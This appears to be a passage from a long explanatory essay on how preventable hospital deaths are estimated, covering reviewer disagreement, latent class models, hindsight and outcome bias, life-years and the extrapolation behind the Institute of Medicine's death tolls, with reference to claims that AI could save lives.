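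Hayward and colleagues also showed that statistical methods that allow for measurement error give much more accurate rates from a few reviews of each case, so nobody has to recruit 50 doctors per file. A verdict on one patient takes twelve reviews, but a researcher who only wants a rate can estimate the noise across the whole sample and remove it, as long as enough files have had more than one reader.

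### The Ottawa deaths

Removing the noise requires a model, and the choice of model can greatly change the answer. The man with the shoulder pain was one of 480 people who died in The Ottawa Hospital over about three months in 2013. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) had a nurse and a physician independently summarise each patient's care, and a second physician combined the two summaries. Four doctors, drawn at random from a group of 13, then rated every death from 0 to 100.

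Four out of five ratings were zero, and only 51 of the 1,920 (2.7%) were above 50. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.14, lower than in the British and American files. Averaging four such reviewers would raise the reliability to about 0.39, according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

Kobewka and colleagues used latent class analysis, which assumes that each death belongs to one of a few hidden groups and that all deaths in a group have the same chances of receiving a low, middling or high rating. A computer then searches for the group sizes and chances that best fit the ratings. With two groups, the model put 91.6% of the deaths in one the researchers labelled "nonpreventable" and 8.4% in one they labelled "possibly preventable".

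The label "possibly preventable" needs care, because a reviewer had only a 25% chance of rating a death in that group above 50, and a 50% chance of rating it 25 or below. Kobewka and colleagues write that they could not tell how many of these deaths better care would have prevented, only that it would be a fraction of the 8.4%.

The correction formula can also raise a count, as it does with the Ottawa numbers. The model estimates that reviewers detected the "possibly preventable" group with a sensitivity of 25.0% and a specificity of 99.4%. Applying these estimates to the 2.7% of ratings above 50 gives 8.4%, three times the raw figure. The count rises because, according to this model, the Ottawa reviewers missed three out of four deaths in the group, whereas the invented reviewer labelled too many deaths preventable. But the specificity estimate, which matters most, is very uncertain, with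 a 95% confidence interval from 54.6% to 99.7%.

In his thesis on the same data, Kobewka tried models with two or three groups and divided the 0–100 scale into two to six bands. The share of deaths in the "possibly preventable" group ranged from 1.1% to 14.6%, and tended to be smaller when the group's members were more likely to get high ratings. The 8.4% is therefore one of several estimates that the same ratings could have produced.

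The thesis also gives a different estimate of the reviewers' accuracy. Measured against the 11 deaths that one of the models picked out, their average sensitivity was 63% and their average specificity 95%. These values are close to the invented reviewer's, but they cannot hold for the Ottawa ratings as a whole. Reviewers with 95% specificity would falsely label about 5% of deaths as preventable, yet only 2.7% of the ratings were above 50, so the correction formula returns a negative rate.

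Most of the difference between the 8.4% in Ottawa and the figure of under 1% from the British and American files is probably due to what the two models count. The lower figure is an estimate of how many deaths an average reviewer would rate as more likely preventable than not, while the Ottawa figure is an estimate of the size of a group about which reviewers disagree. Only five of the 11 deaths that Kobewka's model picked out had an average rating above 50, and five out of 480 is about 1%.

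Kobewka also gave all 13 reviewers ten invented cases, five written to be highly preventable and five to be clearly not preventable. None of the 65 ratings for the unpreventable cases was above 50, but only 31 of the 65 ratings for the preventable cases were. One of the preventable cases involved a harmful act, and every reviewer rated it at 90 or more. The other four involved something staff had failed to do, and their ratings varied widely, ranging from 0 to 95 for one case.

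Ten cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. Still, Blease and Pearl expect AI to reduce misdiagnosis, and a missed diagnosis is a failure to do something. If the Ottawa pattern holds more widely, reviewers agree least about the deaths most relevant to Blease and Pearl's argument.

### Discussion, random assignment and modelling

Hospitals often have reviewers talk to settle disagreements. A Dutch hospital in Maastricht had a committee of specialists discuss every case. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, tested whether the committee would reach the same conclusions twice. They gave it 50 files of patients who had died, which it had judged some years earlier, and concealed the first verdicts.

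The committee was fairly consistent about whether care had harmed the patient. It found 25 adverse events the first time and 28 the second, with 22 in common, for a kappa of 0.64. It was much less consistent about whether anyone could have prevented the harm. It called 17 of the 25 events potentially preventable in the first round and 11 of the 28 in the second, for a kappa of 0.32. When a different doctor studied the file and presented it the second time, kappa fell to 0.03, which is almost no better than chance.

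That last figure comes from only a few cases, and its confidence interval reaches 0.55, but it suggests that the presenter's opinion swayed the other reviewers. The study also helps explain why counts of adverse events are easier to defend than counts of preventable ones, even when the same people produce both.

Klein and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which pairs of reviewers discussed their cases, and kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.40. Kobewka, summarising the research, writes that discussion makes reviewers agree more but doesn't make them more accurate. Two people who discuss a case will naturally agree more, but another pair might have reached the opposite answer. Discussion also makes averaging less useful, because the Spearman–Brown formula assumes independent reviews, and the reviews of two doctors who have persuaded each other are closer to one review than to two.

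A study gains more by having its reviewers work separately and assigning files to them at random. Without random assignment, a strict doctor who reads all the files from one hospital will make that hospital look dangerous, and no statistical model can separate the doctor's strictness from the hospital's safety. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues conclude that a health system should not let hospitals rely on their own staff to review their deaths. A comparison with AI needs the same precaution, because if one panel reads the AI's cases and another reads the doctors', a difference between the panels could be mistaken for a difference in safety.

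With several independent ratings of each file, researchers can estimate how often reviewers err even though nobody knows the right answers. *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* (Walter and Irwig) describes how patterns of agreement can reveal sensitivity and specificity under certain conditions. *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty* (Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania, 2007) applied a Bayesian version of this approach to adverse events. The Ottawa analysis belongs to the same family, and its shifting answers are a reason to look for results from more than one model.

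Such models usually assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. An error that they all share looks like agreement, so adding reviewers makes the estimate more precise without reducing that error. The American reviewers may have shared a bias towards undercounting preventable deaths. In a critique published by APSF (2001), a patient safety foundation, Lucian Leape argued that many of the doctors who read the veterans' files probably wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things were not as bad as people said. Other shared errors could raise the count, since every reviewer in these studies of deaths knew before opening the file that the patient had died.

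## How knowing the outcome changes the verdict on care

A reviewer who knows that a patient died can misjudge the patient's care in two ways. *Hindsight bias* makes the death seem more foreseeable than it was, so the reviewer thinks the doctors should have predicted it. *Outcome bias* makes the doctors' decision seem worse because the patient died, even when the reviewer knows exactly how risky the decision was.

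Either bias could inflate a count of preventable deaths. If knowing the outcome led the hypothetical reviewer to wrongly blame the care in 10% of the unpreventable deaths instead of 5%, she would count 112 preventable deaths instead of 63, although only 20 were preventable.

### The two founding experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiment on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted it as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group was not told how the event ended. The other four groups each read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had occurred, and only one group's sentence was true.

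Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while students who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate of their chances from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in all of them the reported outcome seemed more likely to students who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds shifted most for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, and a death after a routine appointment usually seems unlikely beforehand.

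The ending also changed which details seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution from early defeats. A reviewer who knows how a patient died may likewise pick out the one abnormal test result, among dozens, that pointed to the cause of death.

Some of this could be legitimate learning, since a Gurkha victory is evidence that the Gurkhas were stronger than they sounded. But Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average.

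In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). To isolate outcome bias, they told the students the risks. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated that decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

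The students knew the risk was 8% in both versions, so the death had no bearing on whether the physician had been right to take it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them afterwards whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but those seven had also rated the successful decisions higher.

Outside an experiment, a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision because, as Baron and Hershey point out, a judge often doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. If a patient's notes are sparse, a reviewer can reasonably take a sudden death as a sign that the patient looked sicker than the notes suggest. The bias is giving the outcome more weight than it deserves as evidence.

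### Experiments with doctors

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested 112 practising anaesthetists on 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. They wrote a second version of each case, switching the injury between temporary and permanent and changing nothing else. The anaesthetists were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the injury was permanent. Because every version ended in harm, the experiment shows only how the severity of an injury affects the judgment.

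St Emlyn's' *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* reviews a 2019 study in which Banham-Hall and Stevens asked 93 British clinicians to read three cases and score the care each patient had received before going home. Each case ended in either full recovery or death. The clinicians rated the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died the next day. For a patient with a headache, the rating fell from adequate to poor if the patient died, but for one with chest pain the outcome made no clear difference. Senior clinicians were as biased as junior ones. The study was small and apparently came from a single hospital, and each case drew the full range of scores, from very poor to excellent.

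A Dutch experiment adds a group that learned no outcome, so we can see whether bad outcomes lower ratings of care or good outcomes raise them. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, gave 191 emergency doctors and GPs four cases with randomly assigned outcomes. The table shows the share who rated the care adequate in the three cases where the outcome affected ratings.

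| Case | No outcome given | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 84% | 88% | 44% |
| Trauma | 31% | 43% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 8% | 24% | 5% |

The researchers had chosen the abdominal pain case as an example of good care, and nearly all of the outcome's effect came from the bad ending, which lowered approval. They had chosen the chest pain case as an example of poor care, and a good ending tripled the share of doctors who approved. In the fourth case, a headache that the patient's doctors had handled excellently, the ending made no difference to approval.

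Plaum and colleagues measured hindsight bias in the same doctors by asking how likely a bad outcome had been. For abdominal pain, doctors who did not learn the outcome put the chance at 15% on average, while those who learned that it was bad put it at 32%. Some of the harsher ratings may therefore come from doctors who thought the danger had been obvious.

In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 doctors who supervise trainee GPs marked the trainee's reasoning in six cases. Each case had two versions, in which the trainee made the same mistake but the patient's outcome differed. In one case, the trainee treated breathlessness as pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovered on antibiotics in one version and got worse because of a clot in the other. The average mark was 6.26 out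 of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the outcome alone moved the average from a pass to a fail.

These were all short written cases. A full hospital file might give reviewers more to go on than the outcome, but it would also give them more details to reinterpret. Judgments of misdiagnosis are especially prone to hindsight because, as *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains, reviewers have more information when they decide whether a diagnosis was wrong than the doctor had when making it.

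### When the outcome matters less

Some experiments found little or no effect on the final verdict. *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* (Relias Media) describes a University of Iowa survey that asked doctors whether patients in malpractice cases should have seen a specialist. Changing the patient's outcome barely altered the answers, but changing the symptoms altered them substantially. Most of the family doctors supported a colleague whose patient had died of a heart attack after unusual symptoms, while 80% faulted one whose patient had survived a late diagnosis of appendicitis. The researchers wrote only three variations, based on two cases, so the test of changing outcomes and symptoms is limited.

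LeBourgeois, Pinals and colleagues (2007), in *Hindsight Bias Among Psychiatrists*, gave 235 American psychiatrists two cases in which a psychiatrist had released a patient, one suicidal and the other potentially violent. Half the participants learned that the suicidal patient had shot himself two days later and that the potentially violent patient had killed a man within a week. They rated the risk at release higher than the other participants did, but were not significantly more likely to call the care negligent.

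The most relevant contrary result is that the severity of the outcome hardly changed how avoidable people judged an incident to be. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 members of the public, healthcare staff and safety experts three hospital incidents, each with an investigation's findings. The patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of avoidability were 4.02 for little or no harm and 3.98 for a death, while ratings of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 to 3.25.

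This result is some reassurance that a death does not make an incident look more avoidable than a near miss does, which matters because counts of preventable deaths depend more on avoidability than on blame. But the participants rated all the incidents as highly avoidable, and Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight may have been the cause. Everyone knew that something had gone wrong, even when the patient was unharmed. They also judged whether staff could have avoided the incident, such as a fall or a wrong dose, not whether the patient would otherwise have lived.

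The wording of the question may explain part of the disagreement. The Iowa doctors judged one specific action and the psychiatrists judged whether care met a professional standard, while most of the experiments that found large effects asked for a general rating of quality. Specific questions probably reduce the bias, but they don't eliminate it. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which judges could not set aside their knowledge of the outcome when deciding whether someone had been negligent.

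### Reviewing only the deaths

Suppose doctors skip a scan for 300 out of 1,000 similar patients. Thirty of the 300 die, and so do 56 of the 700 who have the scan. A reviewer who reads only the files of the 86 dead patients will find 30 skipped scans and may call all 30 deaths preventable. But 8% of the scanned patients died too. At that rate, 24 of the 300 would have died even with a scan, so scanning all 300 would have saved six people.

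The reviewer would also never see the other 270 skipped scans, because those patients lived. If she read their files, the good outcomes might make her lenient, as happened with the Dutch chest pain case. A review of the same hospital's records can therefore overcount preventable deaths and undercount errors.

The low count of errors makes doctors look better than an AI system whose developers check all its answers, including the harmless wrong ones.

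### Remedies and their limits

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome achieves little, as Fischhoff's students showed. The GP supervisors marked each trainee again after writing feedback, but this reflection did not change their scores. Expertise helps somewhat, since the safety experts in the study by Lea and colleagues blamed staff less than the public did. Even so, the share of experts who chose a punitive recommendation rose from 15% after little or no harm to 24% after a death.

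Hiding the outcome from reviewers works better, but nobody can judge whether a death was preventable without knowing that the patient died, and of what. Researchers can get around this by using two panels. The first reads the file without the outcome and judges whether the decisions were reasonable. The second knows the outcome and judges whether a different decision would have changed it. The second panel can still overestimate what better care would have achieved, but it does not decide whether the doctors erred.

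Breast screening researchers use a version of this for *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that readers had cleared. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists reviewed the earlier scans of 110 women whose cancers were found later, either between rounds or at the next one. They first read them without knowing the outcome. For 53 of the women, none of the five saw anything suspicious, and the researchers ruled out a missed cancer without further review. The radiologists then discussed the other 57 with access to the later images and test results, so hindsight could still affect those verdicts.

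Someone has to cut an ordinary patient file off at the moment of decision to hide the outcome. An expert witness writing in *Hindsight bias in medicolegal expert reports* recommends a similar habit, reading the records forwards in time and asking at each point what the doctor should have done next. He concedes that a doctor may have asked a question or examined a patient without recording it. Choosing where to cut is also difficult, because a missed diagnosis may involve several appointments, and a file that stops just after a doctor sends a patient home is a strong hint that sending them home was a mistake.

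Mixing in the files of survivors weakens that hint, provided there are enough of them and they were about as ill at the same point. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, mixed 90 normal mammograms with 242 from women who later had interval cancers, so that reviewers would not assume there was always something to find. But cancer cases still made up 73% of the set, whereas the screening programme had recorded 268 interval cancers among 151,233 women, about one in 560. Radiologists who notice that most of the mammograms look suspicious will probably search harder than they would on a normal day.

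The most realistic method is to have new clinicians decide the case without knowing its outcome or that it is under review. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006) set out to test this with mammograms in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*. The review *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which researchers mixed interval cancers into radiologists' routine work. Radiologists who knew they were looking at interval cancers classified some of them as positive more often than radiologists who did not know.

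This works well for mammograms because the new reader sees the same image as the first. A doctor reading about a patient with chest pain cannot examine him, watch him walk or feel the pressure of a full waiting room. For such cases, a survey like the one in Iowa is more practical. It shows what share of doctors would have acted differently on the same written facts, though the doctors know the case is a test and may be more cautious on paper than at work.

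### Reviewing AI failures

People who investigate an AI system's failures usually start from a bad outcome too. Suppose a chatbot tells 10,000 people with headaches to rest at home, and one of them dies of a brain haemorrhage. An investigator who reads that conversation will probably find a phrase that seems like an obvious warning. Perhaps it was, but hundreds of people who recovered may have used the same phrase. The investigator cannot tell whether they did without reading their conversations.

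Knowing the outcome can also affect how people judge doctors who use AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, members of the public and physicians judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice about a dose. All of them were told that the doctor's decision had made the patient worse, so the results can show whether they judged accepting the advice differently from rejecting it, but not how they would have judged either choice if the patient had recovered.

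Hindsight can also make AI look better than it is. Researchers often test AI on interval cancers, all of which human readers had cleared, so on those cases the AI cannot do worse than they did. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, three radiologists who knew where each tumour was decided which cancers earlier readers had missed, and the study then looked at what an AI system had marked. A mark is more impressive once a tumour has appeared in the same place. Subelack and colleagues also tested their AI system on a comparison group without breast cancer. It gave a score of 50 or more to 25% of the interval cancers and 13% of the comparison group, so a clinic that acted on every such score would have called back about one in eight women without breast cancer.

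Investigators can sometimes have an AI system repeat a decision without knowing the outcome, which they can't do with a doctor who has already treated the patient. If the developer has kept the full conversation and the same version of the system, investigators can remove everything after the decision and run the system many times on exactly what it had received. They can then see how often it gives the harmful advice, and test it on the cases of similar patients who recovered.

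## How many lives better care would have saved, and for how long

In 2001 the physicians Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors*, a study of 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. These are the American files that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues later reanalysed. Hayward and Hofer used the reviews to make three estimates of the share of these deaths that better care would have prevented: 22.7%, 6.0% and 0.5%. Anyone who says that AI would save a certain number of lives has to choose between figures like these, because each measures something different.

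### From 22.7% to 0.5%

Hayward and Hofer began with 179 deaths. They excluded 66 patients who had come to hospital for comfort care or had advanced cancer, and two whose records wrongly said they had died there, leaving 111 people whose doctors were still trying to treat them.

The reviewers rated 22.7% of these deaths as at least possibly preventable with optimal care. That is 227 in every 1,000, but it includes deaths where a reviewer merely couldn't rule prevention out. Counting only the deaths they called "probably" or "definitely" preventable gives 6.0%, or 60 in 1,000. (The 9% that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found in the same files is a share of individual reviews. It is probably higher because the sample over-represented deaths with signs of a preventable complication, and some deaths had as many as 14 reviews.)

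The reviewers also estimated each patient's chance of leaving hospital alive if care had been optimal. According to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), these estimates came to 6% as well. Because a patient who leaves hospital alive may die a week later, Hayward and Hofer considered how long the patients would have lived and in what mental state. They also corrected for noise in the ratings. On that basis, only 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived three months or more in good cognitive health with optimal care, or about one patient per 10,000 admissions.

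The last step both adds the survival requirement and corrects for noise, and the Ottawa study gives a rough idea of how much each change matters. Kobewka and colleagues classed 31 of their 480 deaths as possibly preventable. Of those 31 patients, only five would probably have been alive three months later with better care, according to at least half the reviewers. If the veterans were similar, the survival requirement alone would cut 6% to about 1%, and the correction for noise would account for only the remaining drop, by about half.

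Even the 0.5% is the most a real improvement could achieve, because the reviewers were imagining optimal care. They also disagreed about what that was. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reports that in almost every case where one doctor blamed an error for the death, most of the others did not. Hayward told Patient Safety Alert, in *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001), that outright blunders were uncommon. Most of the "errors" were difficult decisions about very sick patients, and many were differences of opinion. In those cases, an AI adviser would often add another opinion to a dispute among doctors.

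### Leape's reply

Lucian Leape had helped write *To Err Is Human* and the Harvard Medical Practice Study, the source of the report's upper estimate of 98,000 deaths. Newspapers were reporting that the real toll was between 5,000 and 15,000. In *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, Leape (2001) called the new study's objective ethically indefensible, its findings irrelevant and its methods inappropriate.

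Leape also objected on ethical grounds that an error matters just as much when the patient was going to die anyway. Hospitals are full of very sick people who are owed the best care available, and leaving them out of the count implies that errors in their care don't matter. Leape granted that Hayward and Hofer had said much the same, but he thought their main conclusion implied the opposite. Hayward told Patient Safety Alert that short-term prognosis "should in no way be used" to infer that errors are unimportant. He added that improving care may be especially important at the end of life, when errors can cause pain or unwanted treatment.

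The two men therefore agreed about what doctors owe the dying. *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, a Dutch national record review, supports their concern. It found that potentially preventable deaths were as common among patients with a condition relevant to palliative care, at 3.2%, as among the rest. Survival time still matters to a forecast, however. If someone promises that a new system will save 1,000 lives, it is fair to ask whether the patients would live for a week or for 20 years.

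Leape also wrote that "we do not make hospitals safer by counting bodies." He argued that survival time has no bearing on safety work because investigators study an accident to protect the next patient, and he is right about that. Suppose a laboratory phones through a dangerous potassium result and nobody acts on it. Whether the patient had three days or 30 years to live, the fault in the hospital's system is the same, and the next person it affects could be a healthy 25-year-old.

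He also objected on statistical grounds that the 0.5% rested on only seven patients, because 6% of 111 is about seven. That misdescribes the estimate. Half a percent of 111 is about half a patient, which can only come from adding up small chances, so the other 104 deaths could contribute too. The sample was still very small. If reviewers had found seven preventable deaths among 111, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 3% to 12%. Only 62 of the deaths had more than one review, and only 29 had more than two.

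Leape asked two Harvard statisticians to examine the methods, and they objected, among other things, to a conversion to and from *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds. On that scale a 50% chance is 0 and a 1% chance is about −4.6. The ordinary average of four ratings of 1%, 1%, 1% and 50% is 13%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 3%. If four reviewers gave those ratings to the same death, 3% may be the better summary, because the 50% looks like an outlier. If the ratings belong to four different deaths, better care would have saved about 0.53 of a life on average, but the log-odds method gives only 0.12. The objection is therefore serious wherever the method averages over patients. Zero also has no log-odds, and about a third of the veterans' ratings were exactly zero, so anyone using the method has to replace them with some small number. The smaller that number is, the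 lower the result.

Leape also pointed out that elderly veterans from seven hospitals do not represent the country. They probably had less time to live than the average patient, which would make the 0.5% lower than the national figure. He added that no physician who cares for patients could believe such a figure. But later studies of more ordinary patients have found similar figures. The five Ottawa patients were 1% of the deaths there. Ketola, Ylihärsilä and colleagues (2025), in *Preventable in-hospital deaths and years of life lost were uncommon among patients*, reviewed 253 deaths at a Finnish hospital. Among the deaths they judged likely preventable, only one patient would probably have lived more than three months. The Yale meta-analysis also found 1% or less for patients expected to live that long.

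All these studies depend on doctors guessing how long a dead patient would have lived, and Manaseki-Holland and colleagues warn that doctors are not very good at estimating prognosis. Hindsight could also have the opposite effect from the one described earlier, because a reviewer who knows that a patient died may conclude that he was too ill to have lived long anyway.

Leape observed that the 6% was close to the 8% in the Harvard study, and suggested that the headline should have been "VA study confirms high estimate of deaths due to medical injury." But the VA sample was compatible with anything from 3% to 12%, so it would have agreed with 4% just as well. The Harvard study also used only two reviewers per file, so both figures probably contain the same kind of upward error from noisy ratings, and their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

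### Learning from deaths and counting them

England has tried to use the same reviews both to learn from deaths and to count the preventable ones. In *A narrative account of the key drivers*, a history of the country's Learning from Deaths policy, Lalani and Hogan (2021) draw on official documents and interviews with 12 policymakers and safety experts. The health department had considered using the number of preventable deaths as a national measure of safety. Experts told it that reliable figures would need large samples and several reviewers per death, which would be expensive, and many clinicians thought the reviews were better suited to finding problems. The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, still wanted each hospital to publish a count because he believed public comparison would push the worst performers to improve.

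The 2017 policy required hospitals to review deaths for lessons and also to publish how many they attributed to problems in care. Lalani and Hogan see a clear tension between the two aims. A doctor who expects her verdict to appear in a published count presumably has less reason to be frank about a colleague's mistake. Hogan (2015), in *The problem with preventable deaths*, says that too high a count frightens patients and stigmatises hospitals, while too low a count encourages complacency.

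An advocate who says that AI would save 100,000 lives is making a forecast, and so has to judge whether patients who died would have lived with better care. A hospital that is studying errors to learn from them doesn't need to make that judgment, and can include errors that harmed nobody.

### Adding up chances or counting likely cases

A forecaster can turn preventability ratings into a number of lives in two ways. One is to count every death that better care had more than a 50% chance of preventing as one life and ignore the rest. The other is to add up the chances, so that ten deaths, each with a 10% chance of being prevented, together count as one life.

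These rules can give very different answers. Suppose an AI system raises the survival chances of 1,000 dying patients by 10 percentage points each. About 100 more of them would live, but a reviewer applying the 50% threshold to each file would find no preventable deaths. The threshold can also lead to overcounting. If 100 patients who died had each had a 60% chance of being saved, the reviewer would count 100 preventable deaths, although better care would have saved only about 60 of the patients.

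The next table applies both rules to the ratings that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues analysed. It shows preventable deaths per 1,000 deaths.

| Counting rule | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the ratings as if they were probabilities | 175 | 124 |
| Count ratings of "probably" or "definitely" preventable | 93 | 86 |
| Apply the same threshold after removing noise | fewer than 10 | fewer than 10 |

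In the British sample, the highest count is more than 17 times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from the counting rule, though some comes from removing the noise. After the noise was removed, half of the British deaths still had ratings of 11 or more, and a quarter had about 18 or more. Adding up those ratings would give at least 90 lives per 1,000 deaths, compared with fewer than 10 under the threshold.

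The threshold comes from injury law, where a court must decide whether negligence more likely than not caused a particular death. For a forecast, adding up the chances is right in principle, provided the ratings are probabilities. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues warn that the ratings can at best rank cases. Half of the British ratings were 10 or below, and a doctor who writes "10" may only mean "very unlikely". If the true chances were a tenth of what the reviewers wrote, the 175 would fall to about 18.

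The paper calls the attempt to estimate these chances after the fact "hubristic" and suggests asking reviewers how good the care was instead. Health systems could use the answers to compare hospitals and track them over time, though not to count the lives better care would have saved. That would serve Leape's purpose well, but it wouldn't give advocates of AI a death toll to use as a baseline.

A company might count deaths under doctors by adding up each patient's chance of surviving with better care, however small, but count deaths under its AI only when that chance passes a threshold. The AI could then look many times safer than the doctors even if it performed no better.

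### One death, several errors

For *Preventable deaths due to problems in care in English acute hospitals* (Hogan, Healey and colleagues, 2012), recently retired doctors reviewed 1,000 deaths from 2009. They found that a problem in care had contributed to 131 of the deaths. They judged 52 of those preventable, using the 50% threshold, and thought better care would probably not have saved the other 79 patients.

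Almost three-quarters of the 52 preventable deaths involved more than one problem. The researchers list the types of problem, and a patient can appear under several:

| Type of problem | Times recorded in the 52 preventable deaths |
|---|---|
| Clinical monitoring | 40 |
| Diagnosis | 38 |
| Drugs or fluids | 27 |
| Infection | 9 |
| Technical problem with a procedure | 8 |
| Other | 6 |
| Total | 128 |

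If three companies sold hospitals separate systems to fix monitoring, diagnosis, and the management of drugs and fluids, and each claimed it could prevent every death in its row, their claims would add up to 105 lives saved among only 52 patients.

In the study, diagnostic errors made up 29.7% of the problems (38 of 128). If the reviewers recorded each type of problem no more than once per patient, the share of deaths involving a diagnostic error was much higher, at 73% (38 of 52). A perfect diagnostic AI would not necessarily have prevented all 38 deaths. Only 14 of the 52 deaths involved a single problem of any type, so diagnosis was the sole problem in at most 14. In the others, a correct diagnosis might have saved the patient, or staff might still have failed to notice that he was getting worse.

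Adding estimates from different studies carries the same risk. A misdiagnosis can be a preventable medical error, so Pearl's total double-counts the death of any patient who appears in both of the figures he adds.

Counting events instead of people can also inflate a death toll. Among the Dutch patients with a condition relevant to palliative care, reviewers found 103 potentially preventable adverse events in 99 patients, but only 73 potentially preventable deaths. Treating every event as a death would overstate the toll by 41%.

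### Counting years of life

Saving a life means postponing a death, and *life-years* measure how long the postponement lasts. A person who would have lived ten more years with better care counts as ten life-years, and one who would have lived six more months counts as half a life-year.

Suppose one AI system prevents the deaths of ten patients who then each live another three months, and a second prevents the deaths of two patients who then each live another 30 years. The first system saves five times as many lives, but the second saves 24 times as many life-years (60 compared with 2.5). A health service that could afford only one of them would choose badly if it compared only the number of deaths prevented.

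The English patients differed nearly as much. Hogan and colleagues asked reviewers to estimate each patient's life expectancy on admission. When a problem in care contributed to the death, the median was six months and the mean was 2.1 years. The mean is much higher because a few patients could have expected to live for decades. Reviewers gave estimates for 121 patients in this group, and the 20 expected to live at least five years account for at least 150 of the roughly 250 years in total. Of the 52 preventable deaths, 60% were of frail, elderly patients with less than a year to live.

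Life-years are the better measure when two options would save different kinds of patient, or when many of the people who benefit would soon die of something else. The second case is common in hospitals. In a Norwegian study, *Adverse events and in-hospital mortality*, 895 of 1,185 deaths were expected. A plain count of deaths is good enough when the groups are alike, as they should be in a large randomised trial, and better when doctors can't estimate survival with any confidence, because multiplying an uncertain count by an uncertain number of years adds to the error.

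The results also depend on how researchers define a lost year. Ketola and colleagues counted 53.6 years lost before the age of 80, mostly from the suicide of one young adult. Deaths with less than a 50% chance of prevention accounted for 49.3 of those years, so excluding such deaths would have removed nearly all the life lost. But the researchers counted these years in full, as though better care would certainly have saved them. They also counted no lost years for patients over 80, who made up about half of those who died. Using each patient's remaining life expectancy would include these older patients, though with fewer years lost than for the young.

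## Scaling a sample of records up to a national death toll

Most national tolls of medical error come from a sample of patient files. Researchers find a rate of harm in the sample and apply it to every hospital admission in the country, a step called extrapolation. Written out in full, the calculation is

deaths = admissions × share with an adverse event × share of those events that end in death × share of those deaths that were preventable

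If one factor is double its true value, the total will be too, even if the others are accurate. Rebuilding an estimate factor by factor shows which factor has the least evidence behind it.

### The Institute of Medicine's two samples

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) estimated a national death toll by applying the results of two record reviews to the 33.6 million US hospital admissions of 1997. The Harvard Medical Practice Study covered about 30,000 hospital stays in New York in 1984, and the other review covered 15,000 in Colorado and Utah in 1992.

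| Factor | New York | Colorado and Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions with an adverse event | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Adverse events that ended in death | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Adverse events attributed to error | 58% | 53% |
| Deaths when multiplied by 33.6 million | about 98,000 | about 34,000 |
| Deaths in the published estimate | 98,000 | 44,000 |

The New York factors reproduce the published total, but the others fall 10,000 short. In *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, two researchers tried to trace the figures but could not establish how the committee had arrived at 44,000. The committee may have used the share of *negligent* adverse events that ended in death, which the Institute of Medicine lists as 8.8%. That would give about 45,000, though the match may be a coincidence. Sox, one of the researchers, agreed with the report's general argument but told Relias Media, for *Doubt cast on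 numbers quoted in IOM report*, that anyone publishing such inflammatory numbers has "an absolute obligation to document" where they came from.

Most of the gap between the two totals comes from the second factor, since reviewers in New York linked adverse events to deaths twice as often as those in Colorado and Utah. The Colorado and Utah sample would have contained only about 29 such deaths. The New York sample had about 150, which limits its sampling error to roughly a sixth in either direction.

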